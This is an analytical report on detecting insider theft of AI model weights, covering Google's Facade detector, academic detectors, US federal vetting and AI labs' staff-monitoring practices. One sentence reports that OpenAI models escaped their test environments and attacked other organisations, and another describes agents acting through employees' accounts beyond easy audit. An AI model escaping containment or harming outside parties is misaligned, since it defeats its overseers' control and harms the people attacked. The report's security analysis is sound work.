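The strongest public evidence comes from Facade, a detector that Google has used since 2018. It scores how likely a person is to access a particular file, database table or internal site, and largely ignores how much the person accesses, so opening a single unusual document can raise a flag (Kantchelian, Neo and colleagues, *Facade*, 2024).

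The score approximates a ratio called lift:

lift = share of accesses by people in similar positions that go to this file ÷ share of everyone's accesses that go to it

Suppose one in 10,000 accesses goes to a folder of chip designs. Among chip designers the share is one in 100, so their lift, the group's share divided by the overall share, is 100. Among recruiters the share is one in a million, so a recruiter who opens the folder has a lift of 0.01 and ranks as far more suspicious. Facade infers who is in a similar position from meetings, code reviews, reporting lines and cost centres. To train it without examples of theft, Google pairs one employee's accesses with another employee's colleagues and treats these mismatched pairs as anomalies.

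For the test, 15 Google employees spent two weeks looking for sensitive information outside their normal work. One of the four targets was AI research, including unpublished papers, source code and model weights. The volunteers used their ordinary access and took nothing out. The researchers calculated that analysts would have found three or four of the 15 if they had audited the ten highest-ranked people each day, skipping anyone audited in the previous week.

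Sensitivity was therefore between 20 and 27 percent. Ten audits a day over two weeks is 100 to 140 audits, so precision was roughly 2 to 4 percent, assuming that analysts recognised every attacker they audited. This is far better than random selection, which would have found about 0.02 attackers in 140 audits of a workforce of more than 100,000. But at least 96 percent of the people audited would have been innocent of the planted attacks.

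Google's audit budget covers less than 0.01 percent of staff a day. The invented company could match that with 0.4 audits a day, or two a week. If Facade worked equally well there, the audits would cover about 100 innocent people a year and catch perhaps one thief every two years.

Kantchelian and colleagues also report a false-positive rate of 0.0003 percent for single events. Google's logs hold about 10 billion events a year after repeats are removed, so at that rate analysts would have about 80 false alarms to check each day.

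Facade's main limitation is that it cannot detect an employee who misuses files directly related to their own work. Linwei Ding was such an employee. His job gave him access to the documents he copied, and Facade was already running at the time. Kantchelian and colleagues say that Google relies on other defences against this kind of theft. AI companies can expect the same gap, since the people best placed to steal model weights are those who work with them every day.

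### Recent detectors and language models

Papers from 2025 and 2026 often report far better figures than Google's. In *A Hybrid Insider Threat Detection Framework*, Kausar, Muallem and colleagues (2026) built a detector that escalates a case only when several kinds of evidence agree. In their own simulation, which has eight insiders, it had a precision of 97 percent and wrongly confirmed an average of 0.2 alerts per run. When they applied the same logic to a subset of CERT r4.2, with 252 users and 76,622 person-days, precision fell to 58 percent and recall, another name for sensitivity, was 81 percent. They wrongly describe the CERT data as coming from a real enterprise. It is synthetic, so neither test involved real people.

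The 58 percent precision figure is calculated per person over the whole 501 days. The published figures are consistent with a subset of all 70 insiders and 182 innocent users, in which the detector flagged 57 of the insiders and 42 of the innocent users, a false-positive rate of 23 percent. At the invented company, the same detector would flag about 920 innocent people and one or two thieves over the same period, and precision would fall to 0.2 percent. Even on the CERT data, only about 6 percent of the detector's flags were correct when counted by person-day.

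*Insight-LLM* (2025) adds a language model to other ways of representing the logs. On CERT r5.2, its system had a precision of 95 percent, a recall of 95 percent and a false-positive rate of 4.96 percent. The F1 score is an average of precision and recall and must lie between them, but the reported score is higher than both, so at least one figure must be wrong or calculated differently.

The table uses these results to estimate the number of false flags at a company of 4,000 people. It assumes that the rates would be the same there and that Insight-LLM's rate applies per person per day.

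| Detector | Sensitivity in the test | False flags a day at 4,000 people |
|---|---|---|
| **Simple rules tested by Kausar and colleagues** | 100% | 1,265 |
| **Kausar and colleagues' full detector** | 81% | 100 |
| **Insight-LLM** | 95% | 198 |
| **Facade, at Google's budget** | 20–27% | 0.4 |

Reviewing 198 false flags a day at ten minutes each would take 33 hours. Facade produces so few false flags because Google accepts missing most attackers. The other detectors could also flag fewer people if their users accepted missing more attackers.

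Some detectors have a language model read the logs directly. Angdembay (2026), in *How Reliable Are Explanations of Language Models That Detect Insider Threats?*, trained such a model on written summaries of innocent employees' days in CERT r4.2. The score for a new day is how badly the model predicts its text. The AUC was only 0.663, partly because the score also covered the employee's role and simulated personality, which begin each summary. When Angdembay scored only the lines about behaviour, the AUC rose to 0.843. Angdembay cautions that this better ranking on these data does not establish better detection at a cut-off that a company would use.

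Even then, the result depended partly on who the person was. When Angdembay paired one employee's day of activity with another employee's profile, the model predicted the same behaviour less well, which raised the score. A person's role can be relevant context, since a recruiter has less reason than a chip designer to open chip designs. But taking it into account also means that two people can do the same thing and only one gets flagged. Kantchelian and colleagues say Google checks that certain categories of employees are not over-represented among Facade's detections.

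Angdembay also tested explanations of why the model had scored a day as unusual. The explanations attributed the score to patterns of activity inside the model. To test them, Angdembay removed the patterns and compared the effect with that of a similar edit that left them in place. In 33 of 34 runs, a small, deliberately chosen change in how "similar" was defined removed most of the difference between the two effects or reversed it. A manager should be very cautious about giving an engineer such an explanation as the reason for suspicion.

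### How test scores become too high

Accuracy, the share of all cases that a detector gets right, is easy to inflate when insiders are rare. *An Ethically Grounded LLM-Based Approach to Insider Threat Synthesis and Detection* (2025) tested language models on 381 normal logs and four from insiders, so a model that never flagged anything would have been 99 percent accurate. Claude Sonnet 3.7, an older model, wrongly flagged about 10 percent of the normal logs. Its precision, the share of flagged logs that came from insiders, was 9.4 percent. It was less accurate than a model that flagged nothing, but far more useful because it detected insider activity.

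Insight-LLM's three rates are consistent only if about half of its test cases were malicious, which inflates precision, as the vendor's test data described earlier did. In the invented company, two thieves active on five days each would account for 10 person-days in a million. With the same sensitivity and false-positive rate, the detector would raise about 49,600 false flags and nine or ten true ones a year, so its precision would be 0.02 percent instead of 95 percent.

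Data leakage occurs when information from the test cases reaches the software during training. MambaITD used 80 percent of CERT's daily sessions for training and 20 percent for testing, and added artificial malicious examples only to the training data, because examples made from the test cases would have leaked information about them. But if researchers split the data by day rather than by person, sessions from the same thief can end up in both training and testing. The software may then do well by recognising that thief's habits, which it could not do with a thief it had never encountered.

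Kausar and colleagues measured a similar effect with invented e-mails written from templates. Their retrained classifier had a precision of 100 percent when they split the e-mails at random, but 95 percent when they kept all e-mails from the same family of templates together. Performance fell much further when a classifier was tested on e-mails from a different workplace. One trained on e-mails from Enron, the collapsed energy company, flagged nothing in the new set at its normal cut-off and every message at a very permissive one.

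The most serious problem is probably that the normal behavior in the CERT data is invented, because this directly affects the false-positive rate. The simulated innocent employees follow fairly simple random rules, which makes them easy to predict. Kantchelian and colleagues found that real staff vary far more, and they expect detectors tested on CERT data to raise more false flags in a large company than published results suggest. They also consider the 1 percent false-positive rates common in this research unusable at Google's scale.

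### Why AI research is hard to baseline

No published test has measured how well these baselines fit the staff of an AI company. Apart from Google's results, the following points are inferences from how the software works.

Large transfers distort a personal baseline. Suppose an engineer reads about 5 gigabytes a day on 19 of a month's 20 working days and copies a 2,000-gigabyte checkpoint on the other. The mean rises to about 105 gigabytes and the standard deviation to about 435. A 300-gigabyte theft would then be less than half a standard deviation above the mean. Without the checkpoint, and with the usual standard deviation of 2 gigabytes, it would be more than 140 above. One legitimate copy can therefore hide a theft for weeks. Percentiles help, because 300 gigabytes would still be the engineer's second-largest day. But in a quieter month, a 7-gigabyte day might also rank second and get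 the same score.

Logins at odd hours are a similar problem, because people who look after training runs sometimes log in at night. Software could correct for this by comparing each person with their peers, but a research team may have only five members, and four colleagues are too few to show what is normal. The comparison would be least reliable for the most specialised researchers, who may also have the widest access.

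Frequent project changes should also produce false flags, although the evidence from Google is encouraging. Facade updates its information about each person's colleagues daily, and a version trained a year before the exercise detected the highest-ranked attacks about as well as a newly trained one. New files are harder to assess because Facade describes a file by who has opened it before and ignores the first access to any file, so a checkpoint saved an hour ago has almost no history for it to use.

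AI agents may be the biggest difficulty. Suppose an engineer asks an agent to find a bug overnight, and it opens 4,000 files through the engineer's account. The logs attribute this activity to the engineer, so it looks like theft. If this happens every week, it becomes part of the engineer's baseline, and a thief using the same account could copy thousands of files without standing out. Kantchelian and colleagues say that Facade does not apply to AI agents, which have no meetings or managers from which to infer their work, and that how to describe them is an open question. Giving each agent its own account, linked to the person who started it, would at least let analysts distinguish the agent's activity from the engineer's. They would still need a record of the agent's instructions, because a thief can tell an agent to copy files.

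### What a field trial would have to record

A useful trial would run the software on a company's real staff for a year, with the cut-off for raising a flag and the number of daily reviews set beforehand. For every flag, including those an analyst closes in two minutes, the company would record how long the review took, any innocent explanation, and whether anyone outside the security team learned of the flag. It would count flags per person as well as per day, and compare flag rates between teams, roles and nationalities.

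These records would give a good estimate of the false-positive rate, but not of sensitivity. Suppose the company investigated 300 unflagged employees and found no thieves. By the rule of three, up to 1 percent of unflagged staff could be thieves, which is 20 times the assumed base rate.

To estimate sensitivity, the company would need volunteers to act as insiders without the analysts knowing who they were. Fifteen volunteers would be too few, because if a detector found four of them, its true sensitivity could be from about 8 to 55 percent. If it found 16 of 60, the range would narrow to between 16 and 40 percent. Some volunteers should try to get files from their own projects, which Google's volunteers did not do, and some should work through AI agents.

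The analysts should also review the same number of flags from a much simpler method, such as the rule that flags copies of more than 100 gigabytes. If the simpler method flags as many of the volunteers as the software does, the company does not need to build a behavioural profile of all 4,000 employees.

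## What US government screening and insider-threat programmes have achieved

Detection software monitors what people do on an organisation's systems, while screening uses court records, credit reports and interviews to examine the rest of their lives. The US government has screened its staff for decades, and its main vetting agency runs continuous record checks on more than 3.8 million people, according to Biometric Update. The agency publishes a good deal about the number of people it covers and alerts it receives, but almost nothing about how many spies the alerts have exposed.

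### From WikiLeaks to a rule for contractors

Chelsea Manning's leak to WikiLeaks in 2010 included hundreds of thousands of military and diplomatic files. President Obama responded with Executive Order 13587, published in the Federal Register as *Structural Reforms To Improve the Security of Classified Networks* (2011). The White House said every agency using classified networks would have to run a programme to detect and prevent insider threats, name a senior official to oversee the networks, and assess its own compliance.

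The attorney general and the director of national intelligence formed a task force to design these programmes, according to DVIDS's *Obama Announces New Classified Information Safeguards*. In November 2012 Obama issued the minimum standards that this group, the National Insider Threat Task Force, had drafted.

Contractors have had to run insider-threat programmes since 2016, and 32 CFR Part 117 now sets out their duties. A company with access to classified information must report adverse information about its cleared employees to the government, but not rumours. *When Continuous Vetting Flags Your Cleared Employee* notes that case law protects the company from defamation claims over these required reports, but not over what a manager tells the rest of the team.

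Information flows less freely in the other direction. Officials missed their March 2024 target for issuing a policy on sharing insider-threat information about contractor staff, according to the *Personnel Vetting Quarterly Progress Update, FY24 Q2* (2024) from the Performance Accountability Council, the group of senior officials who run the government's vetting reforms.

| Measure | Whom it covers | What it requires |
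|---|---|---|
| **Executive Order 13587 (2011)** | Agencies that use classified networks | A senior official, an insider-threat programme and self-assessments |
| **Minimum standards (2012)** | The same agencies and their cleared staff | Monitoring of activity on classified networks, a team that can combine personnel, security and computer records, and yearly training |
| **32 CFR Part 117 (2021)** | Companies with access to classified information | A senior official, a programme, training, monitoring of classified systems and reports to the government |
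| **Trusted Workforce 2.0 (from 2018)** | Federal staff and contractors who need vetting | Automated record checks in place of a review every few years |

None of these apply to an AI company without classified contracts. The first three also set more requirements for what a programme must contain than for what it must achieve. An agency can pass its self-assessment by having an official, a training course and monitoring software in place, even if it has never caught anyone.

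### From periodic reviews to continuous vetting

Until recently, an investigator re-examined each cleared person every five or ten years, depending on how sensitive the job was. Someone arrested soon after passing a review might keep their access for years before anyone noticed. The reviews were also slow, and by 2018 the government had about 725,000 open cases, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Transition Report* (2025).

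Under continuous vetting, computers regularly check criminal, financial and other records on everyone enrolled. When a check produces an alert, the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which does most federal vetting, decides whether it is valid. Investigators then gather facts, and an adjudicator decides whether the person may keep their clearance.

Executive Order 12968 of 1995 still requires periodic reviews, but under a 2020 directive from two federal agencies, enrolment in an approved continuous-vetting programme counts as compliance (Jones, *Trusted Workforce 2.0 and NBIS*). DCSA stopped offering periodic reviews at the end of June 2026, with a few exceptions. Cleared contractor staff now update a questionnaire every five years and must still report foreign contacts and similar matters themselves.

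The government finished enrolling its national security workforce in continuous vetting by the end of 2022, but progress since then has been slow. By June 2026 it had enrolled 78 percent of everyone it vets, but only 54 percent of staff in "public trust" posts, which are sensitive but don't involve national security, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report*. All public trust staff were due to be enrolled by September 2025. The council rates its own progress on managing risk as "Poor" and does not expect full enrolment until September 2028.

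Computer systems are a large part of the delay. The Defense Department had planned to finish its new vetting system in 2019 and now aims for 2027, according to Czyz (2026) in *Personnel Vetting*, testimony to Congress for the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes. The department had spent $2.4 billion on the new and old systems by 2024 and expects to spend another $2.2 billion by 2031. It still uses the old systems for continuous vetting.

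### How an adjudicator weighs a debt or a foreign tie

Adjudicators assess security clearances under Security Executive Agent Directive 4, in force since June 2017, which sorts possible concerns into 13 guidelines. If a credit check shows that a cleared engineer at a defence contractor owes $30,000 and has missed four payments, the adjudicator considers the debt under Guideline F. An engineer who can't pay may be tempted to sell secrets, and refusing to pay may be a sign of carelessness about other obligations.

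Each guideline also lists mitigating conditions. For debt, they include a cause outside the person's control, such as illness, divorce or the loss of a job, provided the person then acted responsibly. Financial counselling, a repayment plan and a reasonable dispute over the bill also count. An engineer whose debt came from a hospital stay, and who has kept to a repayment plan for six months, will probably keep the clearance. Hiding the debt on the questionnaire would be a separate and often more serious problem under the guideline on personal conduct.

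Guideline B covers foreign ties. If the engineer has a sister in Shanghai, the adjudicator asks what work she does, whether she depends on the Chinese government, how often the two speak and whether the engineer owns property there. Long-standing family, work and financial ties in the United States count in the engineer's favour. The country matters a great deal, so the same relationship with a sister in Toronto would attract much less attention.

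The adjudicator then considers the whole person, including how recent and serious the conduct was and whether it is likely to recur, and resolves any remaining doubt in favour of national security. Because doubt counts against the individual, unlike in a criminal trial, someone can lose a clearance without any finding that they are a spy or will probably become one.

Before a final decision, the engineer receives a written statement of reasons. Contractor staff can answer it, ask for a hearing before an administrative judge, question witnesses and appeal. The government has to prove any facts the engineer disputes, and the engineer then has to show why those facts shouldn't matter. Most private employees have much less protection than this, though a person whose job needs a clearance may be out of work long before the hearing.

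### Coverage depends on who is counted

Screening coverage is the number of people with a complete and current check divided by the number who should have one. It can depend more on which group is counted than on the screening team's work. In the earlier example, 184 of the 200 employees with access to the model weights had a current check, so coverage was 92%. Suppose that another 40 people, who work for a cloud provider and a maintenance firm, can reach the same machines, and only eight of them have a current check. Including them lowers coverage to 80%. Across all 4,000 employees of the invented company, 1,000 have a current check, so coverage is 25%.

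| Group in the denominator | People | With a current check | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Employees with access to the weights** | 200 | 184 | 92% |
| **Everyone with access, including contractors** | 240 | 192 | 80% |
| **All employees** | 4,000 | 1,000 | 25% |

All three figures are correct. The second is the most useful because it includes everyone who could take the weights and shows 48 unchecked people, compared with 16 in the first. The third would look alarming, but most of the unchecked people it counts have no access to anything valuable.

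The government faces the same choice, on a larger scale, about whom to count when it reports coverage. In early 2024, about 2.4 million people cleared by the Defense Department had access to classified information, and another 2.8 million were eligible but had no access. A programme that covered only the people with access could report coverage of 100 percent of that group or 46 percent of everyone eligible.

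Coverage can also rise when an agency enrols no one new. The council has asked agencies to recount their public trust staff after recent job cuts and expects the total to fall. If an agency has enrolled 54 of 100 people and finds that ten of the other 46 have left, its coverage rises from 54 to 60 percent.

The numerator needs as much care as the denominator, because an employer has to decide whether people who start work after only partial checks count as screened. About 80 percent of federal recruits with available data start on a preliminary decision based on such checks, without waiting for a final one, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics*.

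Measures of screening coverage can include background checks that were marked complete but never finished. In 2014 the Justice Department accused USIS, then the largest private firm doing federal background checks, of passing off at least 665,000 unfinished checks as complete between 2008 and 2012. USIS settled the case by forgoing at least $30 million in payments.

Official vetting data have other errors. GAO found more than 60 percent of the clearance data it reviewed unreliable. It also judged 86 percent of agencies' timeliness figures inaccurate, a third of them by more than 20 percent, as the Performance Accountability Council acknowledged in its report for late 2025. Two accounts of the same meeting in September 2026 give the number of contractor staff in continuous vetting as 948,000 and 984,000, probably because someone swapped two digits.

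### Spies who had passed

Full coverage shows that everyone passed a check. It can't show that they are still loyal, or that they will be next year.

Katherine Herbig of PERSEREC, a Defense Department centre that studies personnel security, has compiled the main public record of Americans caught spying. *Changes in Espionage by Americans* (2008) covered 173 people since 1947, and *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans* (2017) extended the record to 209. In the 2008 study, 37 percent of those who had begun spying since 1990 had no security clearance. The rest had one, so most of these spies had already passed screening.

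About two-thirds of the spies since 1990 had volunteered, and 80 percent received no payment. A credit check can't expose an unpaid spy by revealing secret income. Herbig also found that recent spies more often had foreign ties and divided loyalties. This supports asking about such ties, but Herbig's study, like CERT's case collection, has no comparison group of loyal staff, many of whom also have relatives abroad.

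Aldrich Ames is the best-known example of someone who became a spy after he was hired. He joined the CIA in 1962 and began selling secrets to the Soviet Union in 1985, when he was short of money after separating from his wife. He passed polygraph tests in 1986 and 1991 and bought a house for $540,000 in cash. The FBI arrested him in 1994. Continuous vetting is designed to detect changes like this, and it might have found his debts. But debts and a failing marriage were not unusual for a CIA officer. The cash purchase was far more unusual, and his colleagues could see it for themselves.

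Herbig's collection also gives a rough base rate for espionage. It contains 209 people over 69 years, or about three a year. The Defense Department alone now has more than five million people eligible for access, so there is less than one known case per million people a year. The true rate must be higher because some spies are never caught, and theft of trade secrets is probably far more common than spying. The invented company's rate of 1 in 2,000 is still several hundred times the rate of known espionage.

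### What the alerts have led to

For every hundred people enrolled, continuous vetting produces about 1.13 new actionable alerts a quarter, or 4.5 a year. "Actionable" sounds more serious than it is, because the council's charts use it for alerts about matters that nobody had reported before, such as a drink-driving arrest that the driver did not disclose. A slide that DCSA (2021) showed to contractors lists 44,000 valid alerts and 19,000 actionable ones, with the note that 43 percent were "not previously known". Since 19,000 is 43 percent of 44,000, the actionable alerts appear to be the ones not previously known.

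Of the roughly 56,000 alerts with a listed reason by June 2019, 55 percent were financial and 26 percent concerned criminal conduct, according to ClearanceJobs' *Update on DoD Continuous Evaluation Alert Statistics*. Most of the rest concerned alcohol, drugs or sexual behaviour.

Few people lost their clearances in the programme's early years. Hakamaa reports 51 revocations between May 2016 and December 2017, or one for every 22,000 of the about 1.1 million people enrolled. The eventual share was probably higher, because some people had only just enrolled and many cases would have been unfinished. No later figure is available, because nobody publishes how often an alert leads to action against the person.

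At the current rate, 3.8 million enrolled people would produce about 170,000 new alerts a year. The country has caught an average of three spies a year since 1947. If it still catches three a year and each one sets off an alert, a crude estimate is one spy for about every 57,000 alerts.

DCSA would reasonably reply that it looks for more than spies. William Lietzau, a former director, described an alert about a warrant for attempted murder, which came the day after the alleged attack. The suspect's next review was five and a half years away (Inside Defense's *All DOD clearance holders enrolled in continuous vetting program*). In another case, a terrorism alert came three days after the person was enrolled. An employer would want to know about both. But an alert about a real debt or arrest can still be a false positive for theft, and an AI company that copies the programme to protect its weights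 should count it as one.

Officials most often cite speed as the benefit. The council calls the results "staggering" because adverse information now arrives an average of three years sooner for Top Secret holders and seven years sooner for Secret holders. Much of this gain comes simply from checking constantly. If reviews happen every six years and problems arise at random, they arise three years before the next review on average, so any system that checks constantly will find them about three years sooner. The figures don't measure how much harm the earlier warnings prevented.

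The number of alerts is also a poor guide to danger. It rose from about 30,000 a quarter in fiscal year 2023 to more than 100,000 in the spring of 2025, according to Czyz. Jones measured the bars on later official charts and estimates that new alerts peaked near 125,000 that summer and fell to about 50,000 by the end of the year. The conduct of cleared staff is unlikely to have improved that much in three months. The council had attributed an earlier jump partly to a large batch of files and changes to its data sources.

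In 2017, GAO recommended that the Office of the Director of National Intelligence develop ways to measure the programme's performance. At the end of 2021, GAO reported that the office had still not assessed that performance.

Meanwhile, the number of follow-up investigations triggered by alerts rose from 9,000 to 27,000 between April and June 2026. The Department of Homeland Security, which counts differently, handled more than 500,000 alerts in one recent quarter and rated 92 percent of them low-risk, 6 percent medium and 2 percent high. Its average review took 13 days, according to Jamison (2026), in *Contractors Seek DCSA Metrics on Continuous Vetting*.

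Contractors complain that other cases stay open much longer. A security executive at the defence firm ManTech told an advisory committee in September 2026 that unresolved alerts had kept employees from moving to new posts. These employees have kept their clearances, and nobody has found against them. ClearanceJobs reports that companies have no reliable estimate of when DCSA will settle a case, and that DCSA sometimes contacts the employee without involving the company's security officer.

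### Snowden and Teixeira

The two most damaging leaks since Executive Order 13587 came from people with current clearances. Both cases had earlier warning signs, but the signs differed greatly in quality.

Edward Snowden, who worked for contractors at a National Security Agency site in Hawaii, gave journalists a large collection of classified files in 2013. The company USIS had done his most recent background check in 2011, and the inspector general responsible told Congress there may have been problems with it. The House Intelligence Committee concluded in 2016 that he began downloading files in bulk two weeks after a reprimand for arguing with managers. Journalists who worked on the files have disputed parts of that account.

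Press reports also described a warning that a CIA supervisor had placed in Snowden's file in 2009, but the CIA denied that it had suspected him of trying to open files without permission. Arguments with managers are also common at work. His downloads were stronger evidence, but officials told reporters that the NSA had not yet installed its newest anti-leak software at the Hawaii site. Snowden says he wanted to expose unlawful surveillance, and a federal appeals court later ruled that the bulk collection of phone records he revealed was illegal.

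Jack Teixeira kept his access to classified information until his arrest in April 2023, even though his supervisors had written memos about three suspicious incidents. Teixeira, a young computer technician in the Massachusetts Air National Guard, began posting classified material to an online chat group in 2022. That September, a colleague saw him taking notes on intelligence reports, and his superiors told him to stop. In October, they ordered him to cease his "deep dives" into classified information after he asked suspiciously specific questions at a briefing. A few months later, someone saw him reading material unrelated to his job.

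The Air Force's inspector general found that some members of Teixeira's unit had deliberately withheld details from security officials. Earlier reports could have shortened the leak by several months. The Air Force disciplined 15 people, and a judge sentenced Teixeira to 15 years in prison in November 2024.

The government had already enrolled the whole national security workforce in continuous vetting by the end of 2022, but record checks cover things like arrests and debts, and posting files to a chat group produces neither. His coworkers saw the useful signs in person. One incident might have been curiosity, particularly as the unit encouraged technicians to attend intelligence briefings. It is much rarer for innocent staff to carry on after two direct orders to stop, and checking which files he had opened would have taken little effort.

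### What a private company can copy

A private AI company lacks the powers that make federal vetting work. It can't require the FBI to report every new arrest or suspend a clearance, and an employee who lies to it on a form commits no federal crime. It could buy some record checks, within legal limits. If these produced alerts at the federal rate, the invented company, with 4,000 employees, would receive about 180 a year. Even on the generous assumption that one of those alerts concerned one of the two thieves, the chance that any given alert pointed to a thief would be about 0.6 percent. Under the earlier thresholds for a moderate benefit, that chance justifies only a quiet check.

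Record checks would probably have missed Linwei Ding too, since the public record of his case contains no sign of an arrest or unpaid debts before Google caught him. The federal duties to report foreign travel and outside work fit his conduct better, but they depend on people complying, and Ding ignored Google's rule about remote work abroad.

Adjudication is easier for a company to copy than vetting, because it needs no special powers. Before it has a particular person in mind, a company can write down which facts would worry it and what would mitigate each one. It can tell an employee the reasons for a decision and let someone outside the security team hear the appeal. Written mitigating conditions are especially valuable for foreign ties, because a manager acting on instinct may treat having a sister in Shanghai as suspicious in itself.

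The company would also need a deadline for resolving cases, like the one contractors want from DCSA. With 45 alerts a quarter, each taking an average of 13 days to resolve, about six employees would have an open case at any time. If cases took six months, about 90 employees would have one open, nearly all of them innocent and many unable to change projects.

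## How AI companies screen and monitor staff, and what the law allows

AI companies have begun to copy parts of the federal model, with fewer powers and less paperwork. Anthropic's job notice *Insider Risk Investigator* illustrates the work. The investigator sorts alerts, reads logs from behavioural analytics and data-loss-prevention software (which looks for sensitive files leaving the company), interviews employees and helps develop "insider risk indicators". The salary is $245,000 to $305,000 a year.

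Notices like this show what a company intends, and journalists have described some of what happens in practice. Figures on how likely employees are to come under suspicion by mistake are much harder to find.

### What the companies promise

RAND defines five levels of protection for model weights, based on which attackers a company could withstand. Level 1 stops amateurs, and level 2 stops professionals looking for easy targets. Level 3 adds criminal gangs and insiders, level 4 adds the routine operations of the most capable states, and level 5 adds those states' top-priority operations.

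The 2025 versions of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework tie these levels to what a model can do. They recommend level 2 for a model that could give significant help with biological weapons, and level 4 for one that could automate AI research. Level 3 is the first to address insiders, so Google DeepMind could follow its recommendation for biological weapons and still be unable to stop a determined employee.

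Anthropic was more explicit about insiders. In May 2025 it introduced stronger protections for its Claude Opus 4 model, including two-person approval for access to the weights and limits on how fast data could leave the systems that hold them. Under the policy behind these protections, Anthropic promised robust controls against "basic" insider risk, from people who had no access to systems that process the weights. The policy excluded "sophisticated" insiders, defined as anyone who had such access or could request it. This group included the employees best placed to steal a model. Anthropic has since revised the policy.

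The two-person rule still makes theft harder for those employees. Because every engineer has to find a second person, asking for one doesn't put anyone under suspicion.

*AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) summarises a Financial Times investigation in which Anthropic said it runs strict personnel vetting, access controls and insider-risk monitoring. OpenAI has put up turnstiles and "tented spaces" in its offices. At Meta, even senior vice-presidents need approval to enter the building that houses its Superintelligence Lab.

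Anthropic told investors in a securities filing that people seeking jobs under false identities have targeted it and will continue to. Screening is well suited to this threat and few others, because a false identity is wrongdoing in itself and a company can usually confirm or rule it out by checking documents and calling former employers. A debt or a foreign relative is only a weak sign that someone might steal.

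OpenAI's job notice *Security Engineer, Insider Threat Detection & Response* comes closest to a promise about errors. OpenAI wants the engineer to "develop, measure, and tune detection rules" and to weigh preventive controls against the friction they cause. Its *Insider Risk Detection Engineer* notice also mentions tuning rules and alerts. So OpenAI presumably has, or plans to collect, figures on how often its rules flag the wrong people.

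### More investigators

Hiring is the only part of this effort that an outsider has counted. According to *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence* (Ma, 2026), the workforce data firm Revelio Labs found that Anthropic hired nine people for counterintelligence work in 2024, 14 in 2025 and 33 in 2026 up to mid-November. OpenAI's hires rose from nine in 2025 to 22 in 2026, and Nvidia hired 16 in 2026. Most of these jobs pay between $200,000 and $500,000.

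OpenAI has also raised its requirements for insider-risk investigators. In early 2024 it asked for three years of experience, according to Huxiu's *年薪百万，硅谷大厂急招反内鬼专家* (2026). It now advertises for a senior investigator with at least eight years and a US security clearance. The growth has not been steady, though. Zafar's *OpenAI Fires Members Of Team Responsible For Preventing Software Theft* relays a report, apparently from 2025, that OpenAI had dismissed part of its insider-risk team.

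The counts are weak evidence of how closely either company watches its own staff. Some of the new jobs deal with outside threats, such as the threat-intelligence engineer Anthropic is seeking to track foreign hacking groups. Both companies have also grown, so some of the rise may simply reflect a larger workforce.

More investigators can also mean more innocent people under review. Suppose the invented company, which has 4,000 employees and two thieves, has 20 investigators who each spend four hours a day on triage, at ten minutes a flag. Together they could close 480 flags a day, or 120,000 in a working year. If the company lowered its cut-off for flagging until they were fully occupied, they would review an average of 30 flags per employee a year.

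### Years of warnings at OpenAI

OpenAI employees had complained for years that its security was too weak. Five people familiar with its practices told Reuters that staff raised their concerns with top leaders and the board even before ChatGPT launched in late 2022 (*OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say*, AsiaOne, 2026). Some came to believe that management cared more about keeping pace with Google and Anthropic than about security.

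They complained mainly about access. OpenAI kept most of its code in a single repository, and anyone who could open it could see technical details of projects unrelated to their own work. The repository's size and density may once have deterred thieves, but an AI agent can now search it. The company also kept much of its research documentation on GitHub and Slack, where other employees could find it. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Details Security Sprint as Reuters Reports Earlier Staff Warnings* (2026) reports that the sources also said nobody regularly reviewed the security of the internal environments used to test models.

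OpenAI replied that it invests heavily in protection against insiders, criminals and states. It said that much of its most sensitive work is in separate repositories with strict access controls, that the shared repository does not hold the model weights, and that its internal tools now get regular reviews. One source told Reuters that in August 2026 OpenAI moved a quarter of its production engineers onto security work.

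The sources are anonymous, and some of what they describe is several years old. But the two accounts are compatible, because OpenAI can restrict access to its weights and still let thousands of people read about its research.

Wide access also makes flags less reliable. In the earlier example, only 20 people could have opened the leaked file, and flags had a precision of about 70 percent. If 2,000 people could have opened it, precision would be 2.2 percent. Restricting access would therefore protect the file and also protect innocent staff from false suspicion.

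Two other employees warned executives about the security of model testing months before OpenAI's models escaped their test environments and attacked other organisations. The Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026) reports that executives told the two employees testing had to move as fast as possible to meet release dates. The warnings were about containing software rather than preventing theft by staff, but executives faced the same choice between speed and security.

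### An inquiry that reached private phones

In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers for what it called a "breach of trust". The researchers accused the company of putting corporate interests before safety, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Huxiu, citing foreign press reports, says OpenAI's security team opened the researchers' personal phones during a leak inquiry and found that the three had exchanged disappearing messages with an outside safety researcher on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. The messages were gone, and all three denied leaking anything.

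If that account is complete, the inquiry showed that contact took place but not what was said. Many people in AI safety have friends at other organisations and set their messages to disappear, so a search of innocent colleagues' phones would turn up similar chats. OpenAI may have had other evidence. It says the three broke clear rules on sensitive information and that it did not dismiss them for raising safety concerns. CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026) reports that the company also responded to their claim that colleagues would now be afraid to speak up.

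In 2025, Anthropic also advertised for an investigator who could build up its in-house forensic work on phones, computers and other hardware. The notice does not specify whether that means company devices, personal ones or both.

### What the companies have measured

The most useful published figures are in Google's research paper on its detector Facade, but they do not show how many innocent employees the company investigates each year.

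OpenAI and Anthropic do not say in their job notices, or in their statements to Reuters and the Financial Times, what share of people with access to the weights have a current background check, how many employees the software flags, or how many of those flags uncover no wrongdoing. "Strict personnel vetting" could mean that 99 percent of the people with access have a current check, or that 60 percent do.

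Any count of the people covered by screening and monitoring should include executives and directors, because they have wide access and attract the most skilled recruiters. Covering them is difficult, though. Huxiu quotes a headhunter for security chiefs as saying that security teams have no veto and executives do as they like. Eric O'Neill, a former FBI counterintelligence operative, told Fortune that an approach may start at a conference or on a dating app. The warning signs he listed include a relationship that moves unusually fast and persistent questions about sensitive business. These signs are most useful to the person being approached, who can report them without becoming a suspect.

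### Three proposals for screening

RAND's level 3 benchmark is to screen everyone with access to the weights every six months. In the earlier example of 200 people, this would produce 20 adverse findings a year. RAND also recommends giving fewer people that access, which makes the screening less harmful. If the company cuts the number to 30, it has three findings a year to resolve. The other 170 people are not screened, though some will find it harder to do their research.

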